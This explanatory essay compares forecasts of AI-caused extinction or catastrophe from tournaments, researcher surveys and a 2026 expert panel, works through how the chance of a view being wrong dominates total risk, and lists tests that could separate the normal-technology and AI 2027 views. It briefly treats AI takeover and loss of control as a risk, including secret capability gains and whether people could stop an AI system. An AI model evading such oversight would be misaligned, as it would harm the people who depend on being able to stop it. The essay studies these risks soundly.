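In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the most careful exercise of its kind. AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They mostly failed, and the experts' median estimate stayed about eight times the superforecasters'. Even among the experts, the middle half of estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. A follow-up study traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

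Narayanan and Kapoor say they would trust the superforecasters over the experts if they had to choose, though they think even the superforecasters' estimates may be far too high. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended meetings of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

Surveys of AI researchers use a looser question, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It has no time limit and includes futures in which everyone survives. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) gives a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for the 2023 survey. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. A survey from December 2024, reported in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje,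 tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, had a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18 per cent, but only about a tenth of the people contacted replied.

Survey results can depend heavily on who replies. At the Harvard event, the audience's mean answer to a slightly altered version of the question was 50.5 per cent before anyone had spoken. The wording may also discourage sceptics from replying. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions presupposed an existential threat.

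The newest panel estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey conducted in May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die before the period ends. Panellists estimated the risk of catastrophes caused directly by AI under two scenarios: slow progress, where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, where it can match or surpass the best people at cognitive and physical tasks.

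| Who | Outcome | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 survey | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None reported | 10% |
| Experts, 2026 panel, slow progress | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | 2% |
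| Experts, 2026 panel, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | 10% |

The rows do not form a trend, because they cover different outcomes and different groups of people. AI experts in the 2022 tournament also gave a median probability of 12 per cent to the deaths of more than 10 per cent of people by 2100. The 2026 experts gave a lower figure even for the rapid world.

Estimates can also be hard to reconcile when their definitions look similar. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. The risks surely overlap, so the implied figure is lower. But the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave only a 62 per cent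 chance, over a period about five times as long, to an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage.

Some individual estimates are higher. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 per cent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He knows the systems well, but his estimate is still a judgement of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. Agreement on a number would not show that it is right either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the researchers' question, and nine in ten gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The answers are probably similar because the models were trained on much the same text.

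### Why the chance of being wrong matters most

A forecaster who trusts the normal-technology view still has to allow for being wrong. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident in the view, and thinks the risk of a catastrophe this century is 0.1 per cent if it is right and 10 per cent if it is wrong. Her total risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 0.09% + 1% = 1.09%. About 92 per cent of that comes from the case in which the view is wrong. The table shows how the total changes with her confidence in the view and with the risk if it is wrong, keeping the risk if it is right at 0.1 per cent.

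| Chance the view is right | Risk if it is wrong | Total risk | Share from being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.09% | 92% |
| 99% | 10% | 0.20% | 50% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.19% | 53% |
| 90% | 50% | 5.09% | 98% |

Better safety rules in the normal world could remove at most 0.09 percentage points from her original estimate of total risk. If she had reason to be 95 per cent confident of being in that world, instead of 90, the total would fall by almost half.

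The numbers are invented, but the structure fits Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that if they are wrong, they will probably be "wrong wholesale". The assumptions of slow adoption, divided power and workable control would then tend to fail together, so the risk in the second case could be many times higher than in the first.

They quote Nick Bostrom's remark that the chance of error in a risk assessment often dominates when a danger is improbable but very serious, but they conclude that any figure for that chance is a guess, because no model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong. The 10 per cent in the example is indeed a guess, but leaving it out amounts to setting the chance at zero, which is a worse guess.

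The 2026 panel provides a rough real-world counterpart to the invented example. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) agree that the normal-technology view will have failed if "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, equally well but faster and more cheaply, is developed and deployed within a decade. The panel's rapid world comes close to that. If the rapid world had a 20 per cent chance and every other world carried only the slow world's risk of 2 per cent, the total risk would be 3.6 per cent, with more than half of it from the rapid world. That is a smaller share than in the invented example because these experts see considerable risk even when progress is slow.

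### Tests of the forecast

The joint statement, published in November 2025, came from a two-day workshop that July. Participants from both camps looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. They agreed on eleven points. Both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and to matter at least as much as the internet. They think AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still sometimes fail in 2029 at simple tasks such as booking a flight to Paris. They also agree that alignment is unsolved, that current AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that developers should have to disclose their safety measures.

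This makes the next few years a poor test. If 2029 looks much like 2025, both sides will have been right. The *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, so an uneventful 2029 would hardly embarrass them. The statement does contain some claims that separate the two views:

- Narayanan and Kapoor say their view has failed if strong AGI is in use by about the end of 2035.
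- The *AI 2027* authors think AI will probably stop making wild errors on simple tasks within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer.
- Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

Both sides predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks doubtful. The L.A. Times reported in September 2026 that people were using AI to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Whether this refutes the prediction depends on how much the people contributed.

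Adoption data can test the economic half of the forecast sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Narayanan co-wrote, reports a median expert forecast that AI will assist with 18 per cent of American work hours by 2030. If each assisted hour became 25 per cent more productive, as in the earlier estimates, productivity would rise by 4.5 per cent in total. A much higher share of assisted hours would be evidence against slow diffusion.

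Narayanan and Kapoor want statistics on AI use to cover more than hours, and to separate AI that assists people from AI that replaces them, and dangerous tasks from harmless ones. Two hospitals might report the same hours, though one uses AI to type up notes and the other uses it to choose drug doses that nobody checks. If uses like the second hospital's became common within a few years, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow adoption in high-stakes work would be wrong.

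Narayanan and Kapoor's own research tests what AI agents can do. HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, began as a system for running agents through benchmarks. They plan to turn it into an early warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to transform a field. CRUX, which AI as Normal Technology introduced in April 2026, evaluates AI on long, messy tasks that ordinary benchmarks leave out. If HAL gave a warning, testing their forecast would still require watching whether hospitals and firms changed quickly in the following years. It would also help if people with no stake in the forecast chose the warning thresholds.

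Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider long timelines if AI independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, or if it automates more than half of AI research. Automating that much research would trouble Narayanan and Kapoor more, because it would be a step towards recursive self-improvement.

A serious AI disaster by itself would be a poor test of the normal-technology forecast, because the forecast already predicts accidents and attacks. The 2026 panel thought cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure were the most likely causes of an event that kills 50 people. A better test would be whether people could stop the system involved and whether the damage stayed local.

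In the joint statement, both camps said they were still developing shared metrics to tell their two predicted futures apart in advance. Those metrics will depend on what AI companies disclose, because surveys of work hours and tests of released models would miss a rapid gain in capabilities made in secret. The signatories agree that such a gain would be dangerous.
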